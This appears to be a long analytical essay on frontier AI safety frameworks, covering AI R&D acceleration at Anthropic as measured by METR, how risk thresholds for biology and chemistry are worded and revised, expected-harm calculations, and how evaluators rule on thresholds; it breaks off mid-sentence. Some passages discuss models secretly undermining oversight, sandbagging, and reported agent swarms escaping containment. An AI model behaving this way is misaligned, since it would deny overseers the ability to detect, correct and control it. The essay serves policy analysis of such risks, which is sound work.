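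Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If that is true, severe misalignment should leave traces, and the company can treat their absence as evidence that there is none. This argument would fail for a model with strong stealth, because its record would look clean whether or not it was misaligned. Anthropic also acknowledges that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect. A good measure of stealth is therefore especially important to developers, since it determines how far they can trust their other observations.

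Anthropic also argues that a model would probably need more than one attempt, and that each attempt is a chance to catch it. As an invented example, suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of being noticed by overseers. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 65%, while the chance that overseers notice none of them is less than 3%. The high chance of detection is reassuring if overseers can then undo the damage, but much less so if the action is irreversible, because an attempt may succeed before overseers notice any.

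### Artificial tests and human infrastructure

Sceptics doubt that success in tidy tests is strong evidence that an AI system could escape human control. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a program can score most of the results. METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimates were extrapolations, not METR's own measurements, but a gap that large is hard to explain by method alone.

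AI models seem particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below" a year before. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. An escape would be at least as messy as that work, and people would be trying to stop it.

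AI systems also depend on people for almost everything physical. Someone has to supply the electricity, replace failed chips and pay for the data centre, and a large model needs specialised hardware that is hard to hide. On this view, an escaped model would soon run out of money, or somebody would disconnect it.

Others object to the language of escape. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, published in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argue that the summer's hacking incidents were security failures, and that talk of a "runaway model" shifts blame from the company to its product.

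The objection about responsibility is a good one, but it doesn't remove the risk, because a company can be at fault for weak security while its system also does something nobody there intended. The objection that the conditions were artificial applies only to the test in which the Hugging Face breach began, since the breach itself happened to a real company. It was not the only such case. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review described a summer in which swarms of agents from leading companies broke containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge.

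That last detail also weakens the argument from infrastructure. People can switch a system off only if they know something is wrong, and a system inside an AI company already has the electricity and chips it needs. Its owners may also hesitate to shut it down if much of their business runs on it. The argument is much stronger against a model surviving alone on the internet for years, which fits AISI's finding that models struggled most to install copies and maintain access. Dependence on people probably limits how long an escaped system could last more than how much harm it could do in its first few days.

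Artificial tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. AISI acknowledges that it may generally do this, since better supporting software often improves an agent after release. An evaluator with a few weeks and a fixed budget may also miss abilities that appear once thousands of people use the model. The simplified tasks therefore predict poorly whether an escape would succeed, but they still help show which obstacles are getting weaker.

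## When does AI that speeds up AI research become dangerous?

Many of the obstacles described so far weaken as models improve, and AI increasingly affects how fast models improve. A model that speeds up AI research harms nobody directly, but it could bring every other dangerous capability sooner and leave people less time to test for it and respond. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A doubled rate of progress is one of Anthropic's own thresholds, and the company and its critics disagree about whether it has reached that threshold.

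### Less time to respond

Suppose a developer needs eight months to build safeguards against a capability that today's models lack. At the normal pace of research, the capability is a year away, so the safeguards will be ready four months early. If AI doubles that pace, the capability arrives after six months and the safeguards are two months late, even though no model has misbehaved.

AI can also speed up some safety work, such as writing tests and reading logs. It helps less with work that has to wait for people or living cells. For example, developers had already released newer models by the time the results of the eight-week laboratory trial with novices came out, and laws usually take even longer.

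Anthropic and OpenAI track AI's ability to speed up AI research largely because new risks, including risks to human control, could develop faster than a company can respond. Google DeepMind is also concerned about theft, because anyone with enough computing power who stole a model that could automate research might soon reach abilities far beyond those described in the company's other thresholds.

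Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes two further dangers from Anthropic's August 2026 report. An authoritarian state could turn a self-reinforcing lead in AI into a sudden advantage in war and surveillance, and models with dangerous goals could use their role in research to take control from people. Mowshowitz thinks the list is incomplete because very fast progress could end in disaster even if no model had dangerous goals.

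### Six thresholds at three companies

| Company | Threshold | What would meet it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Its present research staff |
| Anthropic | Dramatic acceleration | AI progress at double the rate, plausibly due in substantial part to automation | The rate without much help from AI |
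| OpenAI | High | The same effect as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Its researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster | Historical rates |
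| Google DeepMind | Automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Its present research teams |

Some of these thresholds concern what a model could do, and others concern how fast the whole company is making progress. The second kind is unusual because it can depend on what has already happened. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only after a model "has been used" to speed up progress, whereas a biology threshold can be reached before any attack. Anthropic's version also counts a doubling that the company expects but has not yet seen.

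OpenAI's High level is the lowest threshold. Its Critical level requires five times the 2024 pace, well above the doubling in Anthropic's threshold. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially".

Developers have an advantage in assessing this risk that they lack in biology, where an outsider may get more out of a model than the company's own testers did. Google DeepMind does not expect outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it can use its own rate of progress as evidence of how much its models can speed up that research.

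### A factor of 9 becomes a factor of 81

AI progress comes from more computing power and from methods that use it more efficiently. In an example from Anthropic's policy, compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together have the effect of nine times the compute. Two normal years therefore have the effect of 81 times the compute. At double the normal rate, the company would get the same increase in one year.

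Anthropic itself points out that doubling researchers' output would achieve much less. Faster research does not immediately produce more chips, so compute would still only triple. Efficiency would have to improve 27-fold to reach an 81-fold total gain (3 × 27 = 81), which means three normal years of efficiency gains in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that efficiency would have to improve at roughly 2.5 to 3 times the usual rate.

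Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at METR, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate of efficiency gains rises with the square root of labour. Combined with Anthropic's example, this gives

r = (1 + √L)/2

Here L is how many times as much work researchers get done, and r is the overall pace, where 1 is normal. The 1 in the brackets is the growth in compute, which stays the same.

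| Researchers' output | Overall pace | One year's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.0 | 9-fold |
| 2 times | 1.2 | 14-fold |
| 4 times | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 9 times | 2.0 | 81-fold |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 135-fold |
| 40 times | 3.7 | About 3,100-fold |

In this model, doubling researchers' output raises the overall pace of progress by only about a fifth. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold, where every researcher has a capable AI assistant, long before its pace of progress doubled.

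Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so they have to keep getting faster just to hold the new pace. She guesses that a doubled pace at Anthropic would by now take an uplift of about ten times, though she calls this figure very uncertain.

Anthropic has used a far more demanding conversion. Earlier in 2026 it estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the productivity uplift it was then observing. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, calculates that this means an uplift of roughly 40 times. Redwood objects that an uplift that large would far more than double progress, and the table supports this. The choice of conversion matters because a company whose researchers are 12 times as productive would be well short of a doubling on Anthropic's estimate but past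 it on Cotra's.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR tried to measure how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using internal benchmark scores, training metrics, staffing data and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

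The main published estimate of how much capability growth has accelerated comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

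These differences are larger than they look because progress compounds. Based on the figures in Anthropic's example, a pace of 1.3 leads to a 17-fold improvement in a year, compared with 65-fold at 1.9 and 729-fold at 3.

Unreleased models made it more credible that the pace of progress had changed lastingly. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. The internal models continue the faster trend. However, Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which could make the later rise look bigger than it was.

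METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration by October to AI, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

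Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the 80% estimate is too high because it leaves out the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. In the model he uses, the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone multiplies that rate by about 1.46, while doubling both labour and compute doubles it, so much of the gain depends on the extra compute. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. One could reply that AI is still an indirect cause if its help made the extra compute worth buying.

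Outsiders can't settle the question from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it free access to models. The lack of payment makes METR's judgement more credible, but readers still have to take much of it on trust.

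### How much faster do researchers work?

Other measurements give very different numbers, largely because they measure different things. In October, Anthropic's employees estimated in informal Slack polls that they were working about 12 times as fast with the company's best internal model, which METR considered very loose evidence. In a METR survey published in May, participants reported a median threefold speed-up but only a 1.4- to 2-fold rise in the value of their work, and METR (2026) had reasons to suspect even those answers were too high. People may use AI for many tasks they would not otherwise have thought worth doing.

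Randomised trials don't rely on people's impressions, but they have become hard to run. In February METR (2026) announced that its latest trial with software developers no longer gave a reliable signal, because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from AI, so the trial would underestimate its benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

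Counting output is also an imperfect way to measure how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies a more than 2x uplift for researchers, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

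A model can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, so acceleration is likely to come well before full automation. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. In a pre-release test, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research.

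### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In May, before the latest figures, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The company had relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully replacing researchers.

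On July 8 Anthropic replaced a simpler statement of the threshold with detailed conditions. A doubling now counts only if progress is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. More broadly, he expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and he thinks they should honour it anyway.

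Anthropic says it has met neither test and gives separate reasons for each. On substitution, it wrote in July that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its scientists and engineers. Its August report added results from CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a full substitute would score about 85%. But CoBench is an uncertain guide. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 only 50.3%, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Preview reliably solved.

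Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. It also believed that AI had not caused the jump in capability at Mythos Preview. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

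METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic disclosed in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration test. It nevertheless ruled that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the test. Mowshowitz objected that METR had just estimated an acceleration of 1.9 times, potentially up to 3. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

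The policy's wording partly supports Anthropic. An estimate of 1.9 falls short of a doubling. METR also compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024, which included a slow stretch, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed. Automation also only has to be a plausible and substantial cause, and even Tadepalli's estimate of less than half could meet that condition.

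The critics have the better case, mainly because Anthropic describes the threshold as a potential early warning. No available measurement can distinguish a pace of 1.9 from one of 2.1, so waiting for a clear reading above two would use up the time the warning is supposed to provide.

### When acceleration feeds on itself

The danger Anthropic considers most acute is a speedup much larger than a doubling. Better models would speed up research, which would produce better models sooner, until a single year brought an improvement of 1,000 to 10 billion times. On the figures in Anthropic's example, that is about 3 to 10.5 normal years of progress in one year. The top of METR's range, three times the normal pace, is close to the lower end.

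Cotra writes that naively extrapolating the present trend leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. The trend could instead level off, because ideas get harder to find and experiments still need computing power. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sceptical forecasts have done badly so far. For example, Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

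Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. Tadepalli's argument suggests that if computing power for experiments explains much of the acceleration, governments could slow it by restricting that computing power, because even very fast researchers gain little from ideas they cannot test.

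## How are risk thresholds set, and can domains be compared?

Whether Anthropic has crossed its acceleration threshold depends on both METR's measurements and the threshold's wording. Developers set most thresholds by imagining a disaster and describing in words the AI ability that would make it easier to cause. They could instead decide how much risk to tolerate, then calculate which abilities would exceed that level. This would let them compare very different dangers on one scale, but nobody has the numbers needed for the calculation.

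### From a disaster to a threshold

The three companies use different terms but set thresholds in much the same way. Staff first choose a harm scenario. For OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry, the scenario is more frequent terrorist attacks with known kinds of weapons. Staff then ask what prevents such attacks today, and the usual answer for small groups is a lack of expertise.

The threshold describes the ability that would remove this obstacle. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means help they would not otherwise have had.

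Developers also need an earlier warning level, because models may improve between tests. Google DeepMind calls this an alert threshold and sets it slightly below the critical level. Suppose a test score of 80 marks the critical level, scores rise by 5 points every three months, and the company tests every six months. The alert threshold then has to be 70 or lower. If scores rise twice as fast, the company has to lower the threshold to 60 or test every three months.

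Anthropic's first policy required a fixed sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this buffer with more general requirements because the science of testing was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be.

The last step in setting a threshold is to decide what the developer will do when a model reaches it. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High threshold. If a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

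Developers setting a threshold are most likely to go wrong when identifying the obstacle. In the 2025 laboratory trial, beginners found growing cells easier than the organisers had expected, but many failed to choose the right DNA sequences. A developer that misjudges the obstacle will write a threshold for an ability that makes little difference, and may miss one that matters.

### Six wordings for chemistry and biology

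| Threshold | Who would get the help | Compared with | How bad the attack could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Not stated | "Catastrophic damages" from known weapons |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | The best AI models of 2023 | As bad as COVID-19 or worse, from new weapons |
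| OpenAI High | Anyone with basic relevant training | The tools of 2021 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, from known weapons |
| OpenAI Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | Not stated | Possibly millions dead |
| Google DeepMind critical level | People or groups with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Severe", with no figure |
| Google DeepMind tracked level | The same | The same | "Significant but not severe" |

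Anthropic and OpenAI both set one threshold for helping beginners make known weapons and another for helping experts develop new ones. Google DeepMind instead separates its two levels by the amount of harm. It has no threshold specifically for well-funded teams of experts, which Anthropic's CB-2 covers.

Baselines of 2021 and 2023 would probably give similar results, because OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, one of the best models of 2023, found no statistically significant benefit for biologists.

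*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold is worded so vaguely that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 10,000 people with suitable training, the number who could make a weapon would be one under the first reading and 10,000 under the second.

OpenAI's later legal framework adds examples, but two careful evaluators could still easily place the same model in different capability tiers. OpenAI writes that its tier system "quantifies" what models can do, yet the tiers consist of descriptions. In the tier below High, a model may already give step-by-step procedures and help with common failures. At High, its help resembles a conversation with a specialist and would be difficult for an outsider to find elsewhere.

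Google DeepMind's two levels have the same problem. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, notes that the company never explains how to tell a significant attack from a severe one, although this is the main difference between the levels.

### Anthropic rewrites CB-2

Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold on May 26, 2026. Under the February version, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, make and use weapons that might do far more damage than COVID-19.

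To meet the new version of the threshold, a model has to substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. With its help, a well-resourced team must be able to do all the work, from design to use, that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the new wording a clarification of what it had always meant. It believed that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

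Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objects to the word "clarification". He argues that many barriers together make an attack difficult, and a shortage of top specialists is only one of them. A well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists, and a model that weakened several of the other barriers could be dangerous without replacing any specialists. He also doubts that a model has to help with the whole process. He understands why someone might accept the new position, and he mainly objects to how Anthropic presented it.

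*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* adds that a model's failure to reach the new threshold does not show whether it reached the old one. This matters because Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Opus 4.8, reasoning that the model was weaker overall than Claude Mythos Preview.

The new version is easier to meet on severity but much harder to meet on the amount of help, which is where today's models are closest to the threshold. The old version required damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new one requires only comparable damage. Anthropic's exercises suggest that its models save experts weeks of work without replacing them, which could count as significant help but not as substitution. In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic also says it is uncertain how much the model might speed up attackers who already have expertise, a kind of help the new wording leaves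 out.

In practice Anthropic may still look for it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says the company later assessed whether models can replace expert researchers or meaningfully accelerate them. Even so, the critics are right that this was a revision, and Anthropic used the word "revises" in its own changelog. A company that changes a threshold could remove much of the suspicion by judging its next few models against both the old and new wordings.

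### Starting from a tolerable risk

Older industries such as aviation and nuclear power usually start by setting the greatest risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies do the same, stating the limit as a probability and a severity. A company would then choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and a measurable standard for its safeguards. If a model reached the score, the safeguards would have to meet the standard, and the company would have to show that the remaining risk was below its limit. If it couldn't, it would pause.

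Every company already tolerates some risk, but if it doesn't state a limit, outsiders have to infer one from its safeguards. A numerical limit would also make changes easier to see. Critics disagree about how far Anthropic raised its CB-2 threshold because they have to compare two paragraphs, but they could easily see a numerical limit change from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

To use such a limit, a company has to estimate how much harm its model would add. The simplest estimate is

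H = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D

Here H is the added expected harm per year, N is the number of attempts per year, p₀ and p₁ are the chances that an attempt succeeds without and with the model, and D is the harm from each success.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 groups a year attempt a biological attack, that a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and that a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The model then adds 10 × 0.002 × 100,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many years, since the model would cause one extra successful attack about every 50 years.

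If the company had set its limit at 100 expected deaths a year, its safeguards would have to remove 95% of the rise in the chance of success. Unlike a phrase such as "significantly help", the calculation gives the company a target for its safeguards.

The formula applies only if the model doesn't change the number of attempts. If easier access to expertise encouraged 15 groups to try instead of 10, the expected deaths would be 15 × 0.003 × 100,000 = 4,500 a year with the model, compared with 10 × 0.001 × 100,000 = 1,000 without it. The added harm would be 3,500 deaths a year, nearly double the first answer.

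### How far the answer moves

None of these inputs is well known. The table changes one guess at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Guess | If low | Added deaths a year | If high | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.02 percentage points | 200 | 2 percentage points | 20,000 |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 20 | 10 million | 200,000 |

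With all three guesses low, the model adds one death every five years. With all three high, it adds 20 million deaths a year.

These extremes overstate the uncertainty because the three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The first two could each be off by one power of ten either way, and the third by two. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, they combine to √(1² + 1² + 2²), or about 2.4 powers of ten. This is a factor of about 280 either way, so the range is 7 to 560,000 deaths a year.

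Better tests would do little to narrow this range, because uplift trials measure only the rise in the chance of success. Even if a perfect trial settled that number, the other two guesses would still leave the answer uncertain by a factor of about 170. Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from how many people an attack would kill, which no test of an AI model can measure.

### One scale for every domain?

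In principle, any two domains can be compared by expected harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 groups a year attempt a chemical attack, that a model raises their chance of success from 5% to 6%, and that each success kills 20 people. The model then adds 20 expected deaths a year, a hundredth of the figure for biology. But the range for biology starts at 7, so the chemical figure could be the higher one. A company that divided its safety budget using these numbers would mostly be relying on its guesses.

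Comparisons within one domain are much more reliable. For two models that could help with the same attack, the number of attempts and the deaths per success are the same, so those terms cancel. If one model raises the chance of success by 0.2 points and the other by 0.4, the second adds twice the risk. Thresholds based on ability therefore work reasonably well for deciding which biology model needs more protection, but they can't be used to decide whether biology deserves more attention than manipulation.

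Other domains barely fit the formula. A manipulation campaign may cause harm through thousands of small changes of opinion, with no clear moment of success. Loss of control has no record of past attempts from which to estimate a rate. Automated AI research mainly makes other dangers arrive sooner, so giving it a separate total would count some deaths twice.

Harms are also measured in different units, such as casualties and dollars. Dividing the dollar losses by the casualties in OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives very roughly $100 million per person, and the same calculation for California's law gives $20 million. Neither figure seems to be intended as a price per casualty, but anyone comparing a deadly attack with an economic disaster would have to choose such a price.

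### How the companies' frameworks score

In a study for SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 54%.

All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often rely on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The wordings for chemistry and biology fit this description. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives a rough number of casualties, and Anthropic compares CB-2 with a known disaster, but none of the six thresholds includes a probability.

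A company that combined all the companies' best practices would still score only 39% in risk analysis, which includes setting a risk tolerance. That is the lowest score of the four areas in the study. The same company would score 75% in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow committees and audits from other industries, while methods for estimating AI risk are still being developed.

The scores measure what companies have written down, which may be better or worse than what they do. They also involve judgement, and the standard comes from an earlier proposal led by one of the study's authors. The study dates from December 2025, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks.

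A numerical limit would be more useful for exposing a company's assumptions than for deciding by itself whether a model is safe. When the risk estimate is uncertain by a factor of hundreds, a company could justify almost any release by choosing convenient guesses. But it would have to publish those guesses, and critics could then challenge the weakest one, which they can't do when the limit is a word like "severe".

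### Should one company hold itself to the full standard?

Anthropic's policy used to imply that the company would stop developing or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, from February 2026, lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies separately from what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. At CB-2, for example, the industry list includes making a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard alone.

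Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company paused, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that a single company may be unable to meet the highest standards, and cites RAND's view that the strictest level of security is "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where they scored too well for the company to argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high.

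In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a public warning that might have prompted governments to act, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then defends the release would attract less attention. Other companies might also weaken their promises without adopting Anthropic's new reporting.

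But the old promise was weaker than many people believed. By its second version, its escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent protection. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would be so burdensome. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, but concluded that honesty about limits is better than a promise the company would not keep.

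Anthropic still says it will delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. It says it will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies.

If the argument about incentives is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that it has crossed a threshold. The early evidence suggests that Version 3 has not yet made it noticeably more willing. In November, the company ruled that it had not met its acceleration test, despite METR's estimate of 1.9. Version 3 is still probably a more accurate account of what one company will do.

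### Should rivals' models count?

Google DeepMind measures its weapons thresholds against a world without generative AI. But when it decides whether to release a model that has crossed one, it may also consider which models the public can already use. It reasons that if a competitor's model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

The reasoning is sound for a single release. An attacker who can choose between two equally capable models will use the one with weaker safeguards, so stricter filters on the other would mainly inconvenience honest users. Google DeepMind also says its recommended security measures will be of limited use to society unless the whole field adopts them.

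This reasoning fails when several companies use it. Suppose two companies each offer a capable model with weak safeguards. If either one fixed its model, attackers would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost no risk, even though the two models together add all of it. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry over time.

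OpenAI also takes competitors' releases into account, but under stricter conditions. It may relax its requirements only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

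Google DeepMind sets no comparable conditions, and it should adopt OpenAI's rule of staying stricter than the competitor. That rule would not stop standards from falling, because a company could still lower its own almost to the level of a careless rival's. But if every company followed it, no two could justify lower standards by pointing to each other, since each would have to be stricter than the other. The case for taking a rival's model into account is strongest when the rival has released the model's weights, because nobody can withdraw them. If the rival runs the model on its own servers, it could strengthen its safeguards the following week, and a company that had relaxed its own in response to the rival's weak ones would then be the easier target.

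## How do evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

OpenAI's rule about competitors, like most rules in a safety framework, takes effect only once the developer itself decides that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff test the model, compare it with people, ask experts for their judgement and record a conclusion, which outsiders may partly check. They often conclude that the company can no longer rule out an ability, which is much weaker than showing that the model has it.

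### One assessment, from tests to ruling

In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had reached either of two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones.

Staff first chose tests to match each threshold. For CB-1 they used three automated tests of virology knowledge and planning. For CB-2 they used two tests, built with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, in which a model predicts what biological sequences will do. Dyno has never published the sequences, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Staff also ran the two kinds of expert exercise described earlier, on harmful scenarios and on crop protection.

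The next step was elicitation. For the CB-1 tests and the exercises, Anthropic mostly used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered many of the scores. Participants in the exercises generally also had web search and research tools.

Anthropic then compared the model with people. In one of the Dyno tests, the model receives RNA sequences with a measured score for each, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score higher. Dyno has given this task to 57 people since 2018, all from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of computing and made eight attempts. On average it beat at least three-quarters of the people at both prediction and design, and one attempt beat all of them at prediction.

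Anthropic had defined levels of "notable capability" for each test, and Mythos 5.1 exceeded at least one level on nearly all of them. For example, it scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where the level was 0.80. The exception was a test of evading DNA screening, which Anthropic plans to drop because it doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work biologically.

Biologists who had tested both versions were less favourable, rating the model no better than its predecessor, Mythos 5. They also rated the scenarios they had developed with it as largely feasible. These ratings are not clear evidence against a reassuring ruling, because the experts had guided the model throughout and the ratings do not show how much of the feasibility came from the model.

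In its written ruling, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model passes CB-1, and treated it as though it does. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model falls short of CB-2 because of four weaknesses. The model rarely has original ideas, accepts a user's framing even when the question is poor, sometimes misreports what a scientific paper found, and writes laboratory plans that ignore limits on space or staff.

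### Proving an ability and ruling it out

One clear success can prove that a model has an ability, but ruling the ability out takes many failures. Suppose that n teams try to complete a task with a model's help and all of them fail. The highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is

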